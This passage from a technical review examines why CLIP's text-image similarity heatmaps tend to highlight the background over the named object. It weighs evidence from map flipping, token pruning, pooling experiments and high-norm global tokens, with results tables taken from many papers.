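|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | 12.2% |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | 13.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 18.5% |
| Bi-Modal | 0.336 | 0.361 | 47.1% |
| Grad-ECLIP, $\lambda_i = 1$ | 0.254 | 0.372 | 83.6% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 89.0% |

Raw attention and Grad-CAM do badly on all three measures. In the smaller ImageNet-S50, objects seem to fill about 28% of the image. If the share is similar here, a random point would land on the object more often than either map's brightest point.

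Removing the regions that Grad-CAM marks as important hurts CLIP's accuracy much less than removing those that Grad-ECLIP marks. At least part of Grad-CAM's emphasis on the background is therefore an error in explaining the score, not a sign that CLIP relies on backgrounds. The deletion and insertion results can show this, but the comparison with outlines cannot. The areas under the curves for Grad-CAM and CLIP Surgery match, to two decimal places, those that Agarwal and colleagues reported, so the two papers probably don't provide independent measurements.

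Only the differences between methods are meaningful here. Both tests stop after half the pixels, so the deletion pictures always keep at least half the image and the insertion pictures never show more than half. Even a random pixel order would probably give a larger area for deletion than for insertion.

### The same weakness in OpenCLIP

All the CLIP scores so far for gradient and attention maps come from OpenAI's models. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) tested the same kinds of map on OpenCLIP. One of its tests used the OpenImagesV7 validation set, which has 36,702 images and 5,827 labels. Annotators marked individual points as on or off each object, and the test computes mIoU from those points. With ViT-B/16, raw attention scored 0.94%, Bi-Modal 5.87%, and Grad-CAM 8.72%, even after a search for Grad-CAM's best layer. With the much larger ViT-H/14, Grad-CAM fell to 2.46%.

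These scores show that the maps localize poorly, but not that they are inverted. Bousselham and colleagues counted every point above 0.5 as part of the object. A sparse map has almost no points above 0.5, so it scores near zero even if its few bright spots are in the right place. The gaps were much smaller on ImageNet-Segmentation, a simpler dataset, where raw attention scored 43.8%, Grad-CAM 44.5% and Bi-Modal 47.5%.

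Their own method, LeGrad, reached 48.38% on OpenImagesV7 with the same ViT-B/16. It uses the gradient with respect to the attention weights but, unlike Bi-Modal, does not multiply it by the weights. It also differs in averaging maps from all the layers and in computing each layer's score from the mean of all tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sparse weights. But averaging over layers is unlikely to explain the gain by itself, because Zhao and colleagues found that adding earlier layers made Grad-ECLIP's image maps worse.

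LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP are also built on the same product. An attention output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the score's gradient with respect to one patch's weight is that patch's value vector multiplied by the score's gradient at the output. Grad-ECLIP computes this same product when $\lambda_i = 1$. The product measures how much the score would rise if the attention step gave that patch more weight. In both OpenAI's and OpenCLIP's networks, maps built on it locate the named object much more reliably than Grad-CAM or the attention weights do.

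## Does flipping an inverted map repair it?

If CLIP's heatmaps are wrong only in their sign, swapping red and blue fixes them. A map that becomes accurate when flipped must already have contained the object's location, and the error would come from whatever reverses the ranking of the patches. If the flipped map is still poor, something other than the reversal has also damaged it.

Flipping an inverted map helps when the text names an object in the picture, but it helps less than computing a better map from the same trained weights. When larger models use the flipped ranking to choose image patches, much of the benefit seems to come from avoiding the patches that CLIP ranks highest before flipping.

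### Reversed CLIP

Li and colleagues tried the flip in 2022 under the name Reversed CLIP. It needs no training and replaces each value of the rescaled map with

$$M^{\text{rev}}_p = 1 - M_p.$$

The score contrast, mSC, cannot show whether this works. For any map,

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{p\in O}(1-M_p)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p\in B}(1-M_p) = -\left(\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{p\in O}M_p-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p\in B}M_p\right),$$

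so the score changes sign and keeps its size. On VOC 2012 with ViT-B/16, it went from -18.55% to +18.56%, a mismatch that is only rounding. The new score contains no information that the old one lacked.

The overlap score, mIoU, is more useful here. In the earlier four-patch example, the best mask from the original map was the whole picture, with an IoU of 50%. After the flip, the object patches have values of 1 and 0.75, and the background patches have values of 0.25 and 0. A threshold of 0.5 marks exactly the object, so the IoU is 100%.

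That map was a perfect negative. Suppose instead that the object patches have cosines of 0.18 and 0.24, and the background patches 0.20 and 0.26. The map is still inverted, with a contrast of -25%. Flipping it gives the object patches values of 1 and 0.25, and the background patches 0.75 and 0. Object and background patches are still mixed because flipping only reverses their order, so the best mask covers both object patches and one background patch, for an IoU of 67%.

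Real maps resemble the second example. With ViT-B/16, flipping raised the mIoU from 17.46% to 36.32% on VOC 2012, from 9.80% to 24.80% on COCO, and from 27.94% to 47.38% on ImageNet-S50. Uninformative maps would have scored close to a blank map both before and after flipping, so the originals contained the object's location in reverse. But the flipped maps are still far from accurate, even with the best threshold for each image. Finding that threshold requires the object's outline, so a user without it would probably get worse masks.

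On COCO, the flip even beat a version of CLIP that Li and colleagues had given new projection layers, trained on three million captioned images. That version scored 23.39% on COCO, but it beat the flip by about eight or nine points on the other two datasets.

### How much of the fault is a wrong sign?

In their later paper, Li and colleagues compared the flip with CLIP Surgery, which modifies the attention step and subtracts what the maps for different texts have in common. The mIoU values, in percent, were:

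| Dataset | ViT-B/16, original | ViT-B/16, flipped | ViT-B/16, CLIP Surgery | ResNet-50, original | ResNet-50, flipped | ResNet-50, CLIP Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50 | 27.87 | 48.00 | 62.41 | 28.18 | 54.45 | 66.05 |
| VOC 2012 | 17.36 | 37.36 | 55.78 | 17.78 | 41.17 | 53.85 |
| PASCAL Context | 15.76 | 33.25 | 46.28 | 16.98 | 28.48 | 38.50 |
| COCO 2017 | 9.74 | 26.12 | 35.23 | 10.53 | 21.87 | 29.24 |

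In these eight comparisons, flipping closes 52% to 69% of the gap between the original map and CLIP Surgery. CLIP Surgery uses the same trained weights, so better information about the object's location can be extracted from the network than the flipped map contains, and a sign error is only part of the fault.

On PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16, the modified attention alone reached 43.47%, about ten points more than the flip, so the subtraction step does not account for most of the difference.

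Flipping a map should only reverse the sign of its mSC, but for ViT-B/16 on VOC 2012, the later paper reports -19.86% for the original maps and +18.51% for the flipped ones. The two rows must come from slightly different maps, perhaps made with different prompts. The mismatch is at most 2.7 points across the four datasets, too small to explain mIoU gains of 16 to 20 points.

### Keeping the patches that match least

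In 2026, several groups used the reversal to make larger models faster. Vision-language models such as LLaVA pass CLIP's patch vectors to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 patches per image, usually far more than there are text tokens, so the patches account for much of the computation. Token pruning discards some of them before they reach the language model. A method that uses CLIP's similarity to the text can keep either the patches that match best or those that match worst, and researchers can tell which choice is better from the larger model's accuracy.

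Lee and Choi developed LiteLVLM, which keeps the image patches that match the text least. They based it on their ranking experiment with ViT-L/14, mentioned earlier. The experiment used RefCOCO, a collection of COCO photographs with phrases that each pick out one object. Patches more than half inside the object's outline ranked near the bottom of all 576 by similarity to the text.

The same object patches also ranked low, though not as low, by similarity to the CLS vector, which is CLIP's summary of the image. Part of the effect therefore appears without any text.

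Lee and Choi found similarly low text-similarity ranks in MetaCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on more and cleaner data, and in SigLIP, which uses a different loss. The reversal is therefore not limited to OpenAI's encoders. Lee and Choi attribute it to contrastive training and to the way the text encoder distributes its attention, but the ranks alone cannot show whether either explanation is correct.

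To test the direction of the ranking, they pruned the patches in GLaMM, a model based on LLaVA that outlines the object a phrase describes. The score is the total overlap between predicted and true outlines over the whole RefCOCO validation set, divided by their total union. Without pruning, it is 79.5%. With different numbers of patches kept, the scores in percent were:

| Selection | 29 patches | 58 patches | 144 patches | 288 patches | Average |
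|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the text | 48.1 | 49.4 | 53.8 | 59.5 | 52.7 |
| Random | 57.2 | 62.7 | 68.2 | 72.0 | 65.0 |
| Least similar to the text | 59.8 | 63.6 | 68.4 | 72.8 | 66.1 |
| Least similar, plus context patches | 62.5 | 65.2 | 72.9 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Keeping the most similar patches lowers the score by 12.3 points compared with a random choice, but keeping the least similar ones raises it by only 1.1. At 144 patches the gain is 0.2 points, which a different random draw could easily erase.

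This is especially clear in the column for 288 patches, because the most and least similar selections there are opposite halves of the same picture. The less similar half scores 13.3 points higher than the more similar half. But a random half, which on average contains only half of the object's patches, scores almost as high as the less similar half.

Random selection may do well partly because GLaMM draws the outline using a second image encoder that processes the whole picture. The patches left after pruning are therefore mainly needed to identify which object the phrase means, and a scattered sample may be enough for that.

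The least similar patches also tend to cluster on the object and leave out its surroundings, which matter for a phrase such as "the man on the left". Lee and Choi address this with context patches, chosen for their contribution to the CLS token. Context patches alone averaged 63.3%, less than random selection, but combining them with the least similar patches gave the best result. The experiment provides strong evidence against using high similarity to locate the object, but much weaker evidence for using low similarity instead.

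### Questions about objects and about text

Oh and Kim compared the two directions on question answering, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and their pruning method AnchorPrune. Its first stage ranks patches by CLIP similarity, either as it stands or negated, and fills at most half of the available places. The second stage adds patches that receive much attention from the CLS token and differ from those already chosen. Only the sign in the first stage changed between runs:

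| Patches kept | First-stage ranking | POPE | TextVQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 (all) | – | 85.8 | 58.3 | 1509.1 |
| 64 | Similarity | 80.2 | 56.0 | 1355.8 |
| 64 | Negated similarity | 85.8 | 56.1 | 1420.2 |
| 32 | Similarity | 74.2 | 53.7 | 1245.4 |
| 32 | Negated similarity | 85.3 | 54.2 | 1394.7 |

POPE tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in the picture, TextVQA requires reading text in the image, and MME covers both perception and reasoning tasks. With 64 patches, negating the similarity restores the POPE score to its level without pruning but hardly changes TextVQA. With 32 patches, it raises POPE by 11.1 points and TextVQA by only 0.5, even though TextVQA had room to improve. Negating the similarity therefore matters much more for recognising objects than for reading text.

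The comparison doesn't include a random first stage, so it can't show how much of the POPE gain comes from choosing good patches rather than from no longer choosing bad ones. Lee and Choi's results suggest that avoiding bad patches could account for much of the gain.

POPE also includes questions about objects that are not in the picture. No patch shows the named object in those cases, so a ranking that favours foreground objects regardless of the question might be enough to raise the score. Oh and Kim use negated similarity only as a practical ranking for the models they tested, and do not claim that raw CLIP similarity is always inverted.

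Wang, Yang and Shen (2026), in *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy*, also negate the similarity in their pruning method, and go further by describing the reversal as correcting a systematic flaw in models like CLIP. They cite two earlier pruning methods, CDPruner and TRIM, as support. But the relevance formula for CDPruner in *Beyond Attention or Similarity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the ordinary cosine, with no minus sign. Lee and Choi describe TRIM as keeping the patches most similar to the text, which is the opposite of a reversal. Going by these published descriptions, the two methods add little to the case for flipping.

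Low similarity is also less useful when a task does not focus on one object. LiteLVLM normally chooses half of the patches it keeps for their low similarity to the text. On seven question-answering benchmarks, Lee and Choi reduced that share to 5% and filled the rest with context patches. The average score rose from 60.69 to 61.33 with 128 patches kept and from 53.60 to 55.37 with 32.

### What a flip cannot change

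Flipping is most useful when the text names an object known to be in the picture and a rough location is enough. It reverses the ranking of the patches but keeps the differences between them the same size, so a dog and a lawn that have almost the same colour before the flip still do afterward. CLIP Surgery's mSC on VOC 2012 with ViT-B/16 is +41.64%, about twice the most that flipping the original maps can give.

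Flipping also doesn't fix stray spots. In the earlier example where one stray patch turned the rest of the map blue, flipping puts the dog at 0.87 and the grass at 0.62, so most of the picture turns red. The stray patch becomes dark, which is correct if it lies in the sky but leaves a hole in the highlighting if it lies on the dog.

Flipping also spoils any map that was already correct. The results of Schaffer and colleagues suggest that such maps may be rare in photographs with one main object. But a user who doesn't know where the object is can't tell which maps to flip, and for words such as "grass" or "sky", the map should highlight the background.

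The earlier segmentation example shows why flipping the sign may be the wrong fix. The "dog" heatmap is inverted because the grass patch has a higher cosine than the dog patch with both texts, and a flip does not remove that difference. Negating all the cosines would correct the "dog" heatmap but invert the "grass" one. It would also give both patches the wrong label, because each patch was closer to its own name than to the other's.

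## Does pooling over the whole image move object features to the background?

Flipping an inverted map recovers part of the object's location, so something in CLIP must reverse the ranking of many patches. The first proposed cause was pooling, the step that combines the vectors from all positions into one vector for the whole image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) argued that average-like pooling matches object features to the background and background features to the object, which they called "semantic shift". They made this argument in *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, the first version of their paper on inverted maps.

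Their experiments show that retraining part of the model with max pooling corrects the inverted maps, but not that average-like pooling caused the inversion in OpenAI's models. The counts offered as evidence that object features move to the background are close to what chance would produce.

### Average-like pooling

Let $F_{p,c}$ be the value of channel $c$ at position $p$. Average-like pooling and max pooling compute, for each channel,

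$$z_c^{\text{avg}} = \sum_p a_p F_{p,c}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_p a_p = 1,\qquad z_c^{\text{max}} = \max_p F_{p,c}.$$

Plain averaging gives every position the same weight $a_p$, while attention pooling computes the weights from queries and keys. The last layer of CLIP's ResNets fits the first formula well, with value vectors as the features. The transformers fit it less closely because the residual connection and the feed-forward network also affect the CLS token.

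One advantage of the pooling explanation is that it applies to both ResNets and transformers. However, the two kinds of network also share their training data and contrastive loss, so seeing the effect in both does not show that pooling is the cause.

Pooling computes a new vector and leaves the vectors it combines unchanged, so it doesn't itself move object features to the background. If object features do end up there, this must happen during training, when the loss adjusts the encoder through the pooled vector.

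Some evidence suggests that object features are still in the right place just before pooling. The segmentation method MaskCLIP skips the queries and keys and compares each position's value vector with the text. *Refining Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Regional Semantics and Visual Prototypes* (2026) credits MaskCLIP with large gains in segmentation without annotated training images. Liu and colleagues found that a patch's contribution to the CLS token in the near-final layers locates objects much better than the patch's final vector does.

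### A different image encoder

Li and colleagues first tested whether CLIP's image encoder was the cause. They replaced it with DINO, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs without labels or captions. They froze DINO's weights and trained a text encoder and projection layers on Google's Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about three million image-text pairs.

DINO's attention map followed the objects much better than CLIP's did, but the similarity map still scored the background higher than the objects, with a score contrast (mSC) of -8.8% on VOC 2012. An encoder trained without captions could therefore also produce inverted maps, and Li and colleagues concluded that the encoder was not the main cause of the problem.

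That conclusion is too broad, because a similarity map depends on how the patches attend to one another, which could be faulty even when the CLS token's attention is good. The contrast was also only about half as strong as the -18.5% of OpenAI's ViT-B/16, so the encoder may still affect how strong the inversion is.

Average-like pooling does not produce a strong inversion in every model. In the same paper, Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary CLIP on the three million pairs, without DINO, and measured -3.0% on VOC 2012 and -4.2% on COCO. OpenAI's model, with the same kind of pooling and about 133 times as much training data, was inverted more than five times as strongly on both. Their model was much worse than OpenAI's at recognising objects, so its maps may have contained little information.

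### Attention, average and max pooling

The main evidence for semantic shift comes from changing the pooling. Li and colleagues did this with the frozen DINO encoder in the first version of the paper. In the revised version they froze CLIP's own encoder and trained new projection layers on three million pairs. The results, in percent, were:

| Pooling | DINO encoder, mSC | DINO encoder, mIoU | DINO encoder, mAP | CLIP encoder, mSC |
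|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | -8.77 | 19.96 | 76.31 | -13.86 |
| Average | -21.16 | 17.77 | 68.78 | -4.11 |
| Max | +18.16 | 36.31 | 60.13 | +16.67 |

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the model recognises which objects are in a picture. The DINO figures are for VOC 2012.

Max pooling gives a positive contrast with both encoders, while the other two give a negative one. With DINO, max pooling also gives a higher mIoU, so its maps fit the objects better.

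The results for attention and average pooling are less consistent. Average pooling produces much stronger inversion than attention pooling with DINO, but less with CLIP's encoder, where it brings the maps close to neutral. If averaging were the main cause of inversion, average pooling should be at least as harmful as attention pooling with both encoders.

Because the encoders are frozen, each one passes the same vectors to the pooling and projection layers in all three runs. The "shift" is therefore a change in how the learned projection maps those vectors, not a movement of features between the dog and the grass. This also means that CLIP's patch vectors contain enough information for a map that favours the object.

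Changing the pooling also changes the training signal. With attention pooling in a transformer, the loss acts on the projected CLS vector, not on the projected patches. With average pooling, it acts on the mean of the projected patches, and with max pooling, on the highest value in each channel across patches. The experiment therefore compares three differently trained projections. It shows that training with max pooling can remove the inversion, but it does not show that attention pooling caused the inversion when OpenAI trained the original model.

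In 2023, Li and colleagues corrected the maps without changing the pooling. They changed only how patches attend to one another in the last block of ViT-B/16, without any retraining, and the mSC on PASCAL Context rose from -16.73% to +29.13%. At least two quite different changes can therefore correct the maps, so the fact that a change works is weak evidence about the original cause.

Max pooling also lowered the DINO-based model's mAP, meaning it became worse at recognising objects. Li and colleagues solved this with two sets of projections, one trained on the CLS vector to produce the score and the other trained with max pooling to produce the map. For the second set, they also multiplied each patch vector by DINO's attention to that patch before taking the maximum, a step they called masked max pooling. This gave an mAP of 78.06% and an mSC of +30.55%.

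But a map made with the second set of projections does not explain a score computed with the first. In 2023, the group similarly objected that methods that add fine-tuning, models or layers, including its own earlier method, do not explain the original CLIP.

### Where each channel's value is found

Li and colleagues also tried to observe the shift directly in OpenAI's ViT-B/16. For each of the 512 channels, they marked the patch whose value was closest to the pooled value, once with max pooling and once with CLIP's average-like pooling. They counted a channel as shifted from object to background if the patch marked with max pooling was on the object and the patch marked with CLIP's pooling was on the background.

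With max pooling, many marks fell on the same few patches, while with average and attention pooling they were scattered across the image. Li and colleagues took the scatter as evidence that features had shifted, but the matching rule would scatter the marks even if the features had not moved. An average usually doesn't exactly equal any patch's value, so the mark goes to whichever patch's value happens to be closest to the mean. This doesn't happen with max pooling because the maximum is always the value of the peak patch.

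Suppose a channel has the values 9 and 1 on two dog patches, and 4 and 2 on two grass patches. The maximum is 9, so the first mark is on the dog. The average over all four patches is 4, which is the value of a grass patch, so the second mark is on the grass. The test counts this channel as shifted to the background, although its average is 5 on the dog and 3 on the grass.

The mean counts on VOC 2012 were:

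| Object size | Object to background | Background to object | Not shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 45.2 | 78.0 | 388.7 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 136.5 | 111.8 | 263.7 |
| Above 0.75 | 97.0 | 44.7 | 370.3 |
| All | 114.7 | 78.8 | 318.5 |

For medium-sized objects, 248.3 of the 512 channels changed sides. Li and colleagues considered this large enough to explain the inverted maps. But if the two marks landed at random and independently, and the object filled a share $f$ of the picture, the expected number would be

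$$512\times 2f(1-f).$$

With random placement, an object that fills half the picture would give a total of 256, and one that fills 15% or 85% would give about 131. The measured totals are 123.2 for small objects and 141.7 for large ones. Random placement therefore explains the totals about as well as a systematic shift does.

The difference between the two directions is more informative, because random marks should cross equally often both ways. For medium-sized objects, only 24.7 more channels moved off the object than onto it, about 5% of the total. For small objects, 32.8 more channels moved onto the object than off it, whereas a shift of object features into the background should move more channels off it.

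The bottom row is a weighted average of the other three only if nearly half the objects are in the largest size group. That seems unlikely for VOC 2012, where CLIP's low overlap scores suggest that objects typically fill less than a fifth of the image. "Size" may therefore not mean the object's share of the image, or the bottom row may have been weighted in some other way.

The marks clustered with min pooling just as they had with max pooling. In *FreeSeg*, a follow-up on segmentation, Li, Yao and colleagues (2022) smoothed DINO's patch features over neighbouring positions and then trained the projections on the lowest value in each channel. The mIoU on VOC 2012 was 56.2%, compared with 53.7% for max pooling with the same smoothing, so the maps were clearly not inverted.

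Clustered marks therefore appear at both extremes of a channel's response, not only at its strongest. At each extreme, the pooled value comes from a particular patch. The clustering suggests that a few patches hold extreme values in many channels, which is a property of the features rather than an effect of averaging.

Li and colleagues also compared the trained projections. Between the max-pooling and min-pooling models, 95,381 weights had opposite signs, compared with 32,227 between two min-pooling models with different amounts of smoothing. The encoder was frozen, so the projections must have adapted to whichever end of each channel's range the training used.

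### Average pooling in other models

Average pooling has a good record in ordinary image classifiers. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used it to locate objects without any location labels in training. In their networks, the score for a class is the sum of its map over all positions:

$$S_c = \sum_p M_c(p).$$

Zhou and colleagues trained the convolutional network GoogLeNet with average pooling and with max pooling, then drew boxes around the brightest regions of its heatmaps. With five guesses per image, the localization error was 43.0% for average pooling and 45.3% for max pooling. They reasoned that a weak response anywhere on the object lowers the average, so average pooling encourages the network to respond to the whole object, while under max pooling a strong response to one distinctive part is enough.

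Averaging alone therefore does not push a network's responses into the background. Li and colleagues recognised this problem and left open why CLIP is more sensitive to pooling than models trained on images alone. They also noted, without testing its effect, that a classifier's map uses fixed weights for each class, while CLIP's map uses a text vector that changes with the prompt, and CLIP normalises the image and text vectors before comparing them.

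Two other groups have compared types of pooling in models trained on captions. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, started from DINO and a pretrained text encoder and trained both on 12 million pairs. Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024), in *DINOv2 Meets Text*, froze DINOv2, a later version of DINO, and trained only a text encoder. Both measured segmentation, by mIoU, and ImageNet classification. In percent:

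| Pooling in training | Ranasinghe and colleagues, VOC | Ranasinghe and colleagues, ImageNet | Jose and colleagues, ADE20K | Jose and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token | 4.0 | 46.0 | 8.3 | 78.8 |
| Average | 11.6 | 44.0 | 13.3 | 74.7 |
| Max | 50.8 | 42.3 | 18.0 | 70.2 |
| CLS token and average | – | – | 18.2 | 79.2 |

Max pooling beats plain averaging in both studies, so the choice of pooling matters when a model learns from captions. Ranasinghe and colleagues suggest that max pooling works by sending the training signal to a single position, whereas averaging spreads it over all positions. If a dog appears in different places in different photographs, the simplest way to match the word "dog" every time is to update the features at the dog's position.

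Their other runs fit this idea. When they froze the image encoder, so that the training signal could not reach the patches, the VOC score with max pooling fell from 50.8% to 10.4%. The score was only 22.5% when the encoder started from weights pretrained on ImageNet labels instead of DINO's weights. This mechanism cannot explain the frozen-encoder experiments of Li and colleagues, where only the projections and, with DINO, the text encoder were trained.

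The last row of Jose and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with semantic shift. They matched one half of the text vector to the CLS token and the other half to the average of the patches, then used the second half to label individual patches. This method segmented images as well as max pooling did and kept the best classification accuracy. Training with averaged patches can evidently teach a text encoder to recognise local content, although good segmentation does not guarantee that the heatmap for a single word is stronger on the object than on the background.

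Low segmentation scores can also occur without inversion. In Ranasinghe and colleagues' example, CLIP labelled every position in a photograph of a bird as "bird", including the background. They suspect that CLS and average pooling mix features of the whole image into all positions. If so, the bird's features would have spread to the background while also remaining on the bird. This could make the two regions score alike, but it would not by itself make the background score higher.

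## Do patches that store whole-image information cause the inversion?

For the background to match a text better than the named object does, some background patches would need to hold more of what the text describes than the object's patches do. Vision transformers have a few patches that might do this, usually in plain areas such as sky. In the middle layers, these patches lose much of the information about their own square and take on information about the whole image. They are called global tokens, and also global patches, proxy tokens, and high-norm or outlier tokens.

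There are too few global tokens to invert a map on their own, and the closest available test suggests that the background bias remains without them. They do explain stray bright spots well, and they help explain why attention maps look so similar for different prompts.

### High-norm tokens in plain backgrounds

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) identified global tokens by the length, or norm, of the patch vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, most final patch vectors had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These long vectors first stood out around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

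The image patches at these positions were usually very similar to their four neighbours. Such a patch adds little information, so the network can overwrite it without losing much. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens to find out what the high-norm tokens contained. The models correctly predicted the grid position of 41.7% of ordinary tokens, but only 22.8% of high-norm tokens. They also reconstructed a patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens.

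High-norm tokens were better than ordinary tokens, however, for recognising what the whole image showed. On a collection of aircraft photographs, a classifier given one high-norm token was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for one ordinary token and 87.3% for the CLS token. On ImageNet, the advantage over an ordinary token was only about three percentage points.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks reuse redundant patches to store whole-image information. They therefore trained networks with extra tokens, called registers, which, like the CLS token, don't correspond to any place in the image. The high-norm patches disappeared, including in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16.

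In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on more architectures. In OpenCLIP's base-size model, a classifier trained on single outlier tokens reached 69.5% on ImageNet, against 59.2% for ordinary tokens. The main finding therefore holds for a CLIP-type model of moderate size, but not for every transformer. In PVT, which shrinks its grid in stages, outlier tokens did worse than ordinary ones. A patch can also draw strong attention without having an unusually long vector, so the two signs can identify different patches. It is still unknown why global tokens form.

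*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about what the tokens contain. Varma and colleagues broke the vectors down into simpler features and found mostly texture and background. Their result is weak evidence about CLIP, because they studied layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers. They selected the top 2.37% of patches by norm, a group that exists in any network, with or without outliers.

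### Where CLIP's patches attend

In *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, Shao, Tian and colleagues (2024) plotted how much each of CLIP's 196 image patches attends to each patch. In the deep layers, almost every patch attended to the same few patches, and so did the CLS token, even though those patches were not on the objects. Shao and colleagues suggest that this helps the CLS token by letting it collect a summary of the image from a few places. Their evidence for this explanation is mostly visual.

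*DeCLIP* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) reports the same pattern after layer 9. When the chosen patch changed from one on a bird to one on a branch, CLIP's attention stayed on the same background patches. In DINO and the segmentation model SAM, attention followed the content of the chosen patch.

*Generalized Decoupled Learning for Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Dense Perception* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of that work, adds measurements from 500 COCO images. The group selected the ten strongest global tokens at layer 11 and traced how much attention they received in earlier layers:

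| Attending token | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patches | 3% | 4% | 39% | 51% |
| CLS token | 1% | 5% | 56% | 41% |

If attention were spread evenly across a grid of 196 patches, ten tokens would receive about 5% of it. Choosing the ten strongest tokens guarantees a larger share at layer 11, but not one close to half.

This concentration would explain why the Bi-Modal maps that Li and colleagues saw in 2022 were dotted and barely changed between categories.

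### From a global token to a bright background

A similarity map depends on how well the patches match the text, not on how much attention they receive. Wang, Yan and Kang (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Knowledge of CLIP in Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, made that comparison for their segmentation method GCLIP. They first used the CLS token to choose the best class name for each image. Then they checked how often CLIP's patch vectors led to the same choice, in percent:

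| Patches used | VOC | PASCAL Context | ADE20K | Cityscapes | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random ordinary patch | 44.3 | 36.5 | 29.6 | 53.1 | 23.1 |
| All ordinary patches, averaged | 51.6 | 53.6 | 55.7 | 80.4 | 47.1 |
| Global tokens, averaged | 75.0 | 71.4 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 66.4 |

Global tokens agreed with the CLS token most often on all five datasets, even though the average of the ordinary patches includes many more vectors.

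This suggests how a map could become inverted. Training brings the CLS vector close to the matching caption's vector. A global token holds much of the same information as CLS, so it should also be fairly close to the caption. A patch in the middle of a dog's back mainly shows fur, so it may match "a photo of a dog" less well than a global token does. Because global tokens tend to form in plain areas, the best match would then be on the lawn or in the sky.

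Lee and Choi describe CLIP's bright patches similarly. In their example pictures, the ten patches most similar to a phrase are scattered, mostly over what they call "globally informative regions", such as the background. They don't report whether these patches have high norms or receive unusual attention, so the pictures don't establish that the bright patches are global tokens.

The GCLIP figures also don't show whether global tokens match a text better than object patches do, because, like segmentation scores, they compare several texts at one place. A global token could have a higher cosine with "dog" than with "cat" and still have a lower cosine with "dog" than a patch on the dog does. Settling this would require the cosines of global tokens and object patches with the same text, which Wang and colleagues do not report.

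### Moving the tokens out of the image

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to control where global tokens appear. They ran 1,000 ImageNet images through OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and recorded the largest patch norm after every attention step and every feed-forward network. The norm jumped after the feed-forward network of layer 6, which is the seventh of twelve layers because the count starts at zero. Strong attention from the CLS token to single patches followed. In that feed-forward network, fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the outlier patches. (A neuron here is one number in the network's hidden layer.)

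Jiang and colleagues then searched the layers before the jump for the ten neurons with the highest average activity at outlier positions, which they called register neurons. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the CLS token's attention moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange several outliers in the shape of a heart. Editing random neurons had no such effect, even when they copied in the register neurons' high activations, so the position of global tokens depends on these particular neurons.

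The same method works on OpenAI's CLIP. Jiang and colleagues used photographs in which a misleading word is written over an object. CLIP named the word instead of the object 50.5% of the time, but only 7.5% of the time when they moved global tokens onto the writing, about the same as when they blanked out those pixels. A patch that becomes a global token evidently loses most of its own content.

They also moved the outliers out of the image, into an extra token that started as a vector of zeros. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, which measures how well it classifies images by comparing them with class names, stayed at 71.3%. When they silenced the register neurons without giving the outliers a new place, accuracy dropped to 55.6%. OpenCLIP therefore needs something the outliers provide, but they don't need to occupy patches. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free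 Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) similarly reports that replacing abnormal tokens with their neighbours before the second-to-last layer made segmentation worse.

OpenCLIP's classification seems to depend on global tokens mainly as a place for surplus attention to go, though the tokens do contain whole-image information. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues silenced the register neurons and gave every attention head one extra key and value, both averaged over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, even though these vectors were the same for every image and so could not store the content of a particular one.

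### Cleaner attention maps, similar patch features

Jiang and colleagues tested whether moving the tokens improves heatmaps, using maps of the CLS token's average attention in the last layer. They turned each map into a mask and compared it with the outlined object in 4,276 ImageNet images. For OpenCLIP, moving the tokens raised mIoU from 34.7% to 40.0% and mean average precision from 79.2% to 82.1%, but lowered the share of correctly labelled pixels from 76.0% to 74.2%. However, these maps are made without text input, and the scores do not show whether the maps are inverted.

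The patch features changed much less. LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patches with one another, located the object in 35.9% of VOC 2012 images both before and after the edit. For DINOv2, the same edit raised the figure from 36.8% to 57.9%. In earlier tests by Darcet and colleagues, training OpenCLIP with registers lowered LOST's result from 44.3% to 42.0%.

One possible reason is that OpenCLIP already filters out much of what the outliers contain. According to Jiang and colleagues, Darcet and colleagues suggested that the outlier vectors lie in the null space of the value projection, so the matrix $W_v$ maps them to values close to zero. Other patches could then give a global token half of their attention and still receive very little from it.

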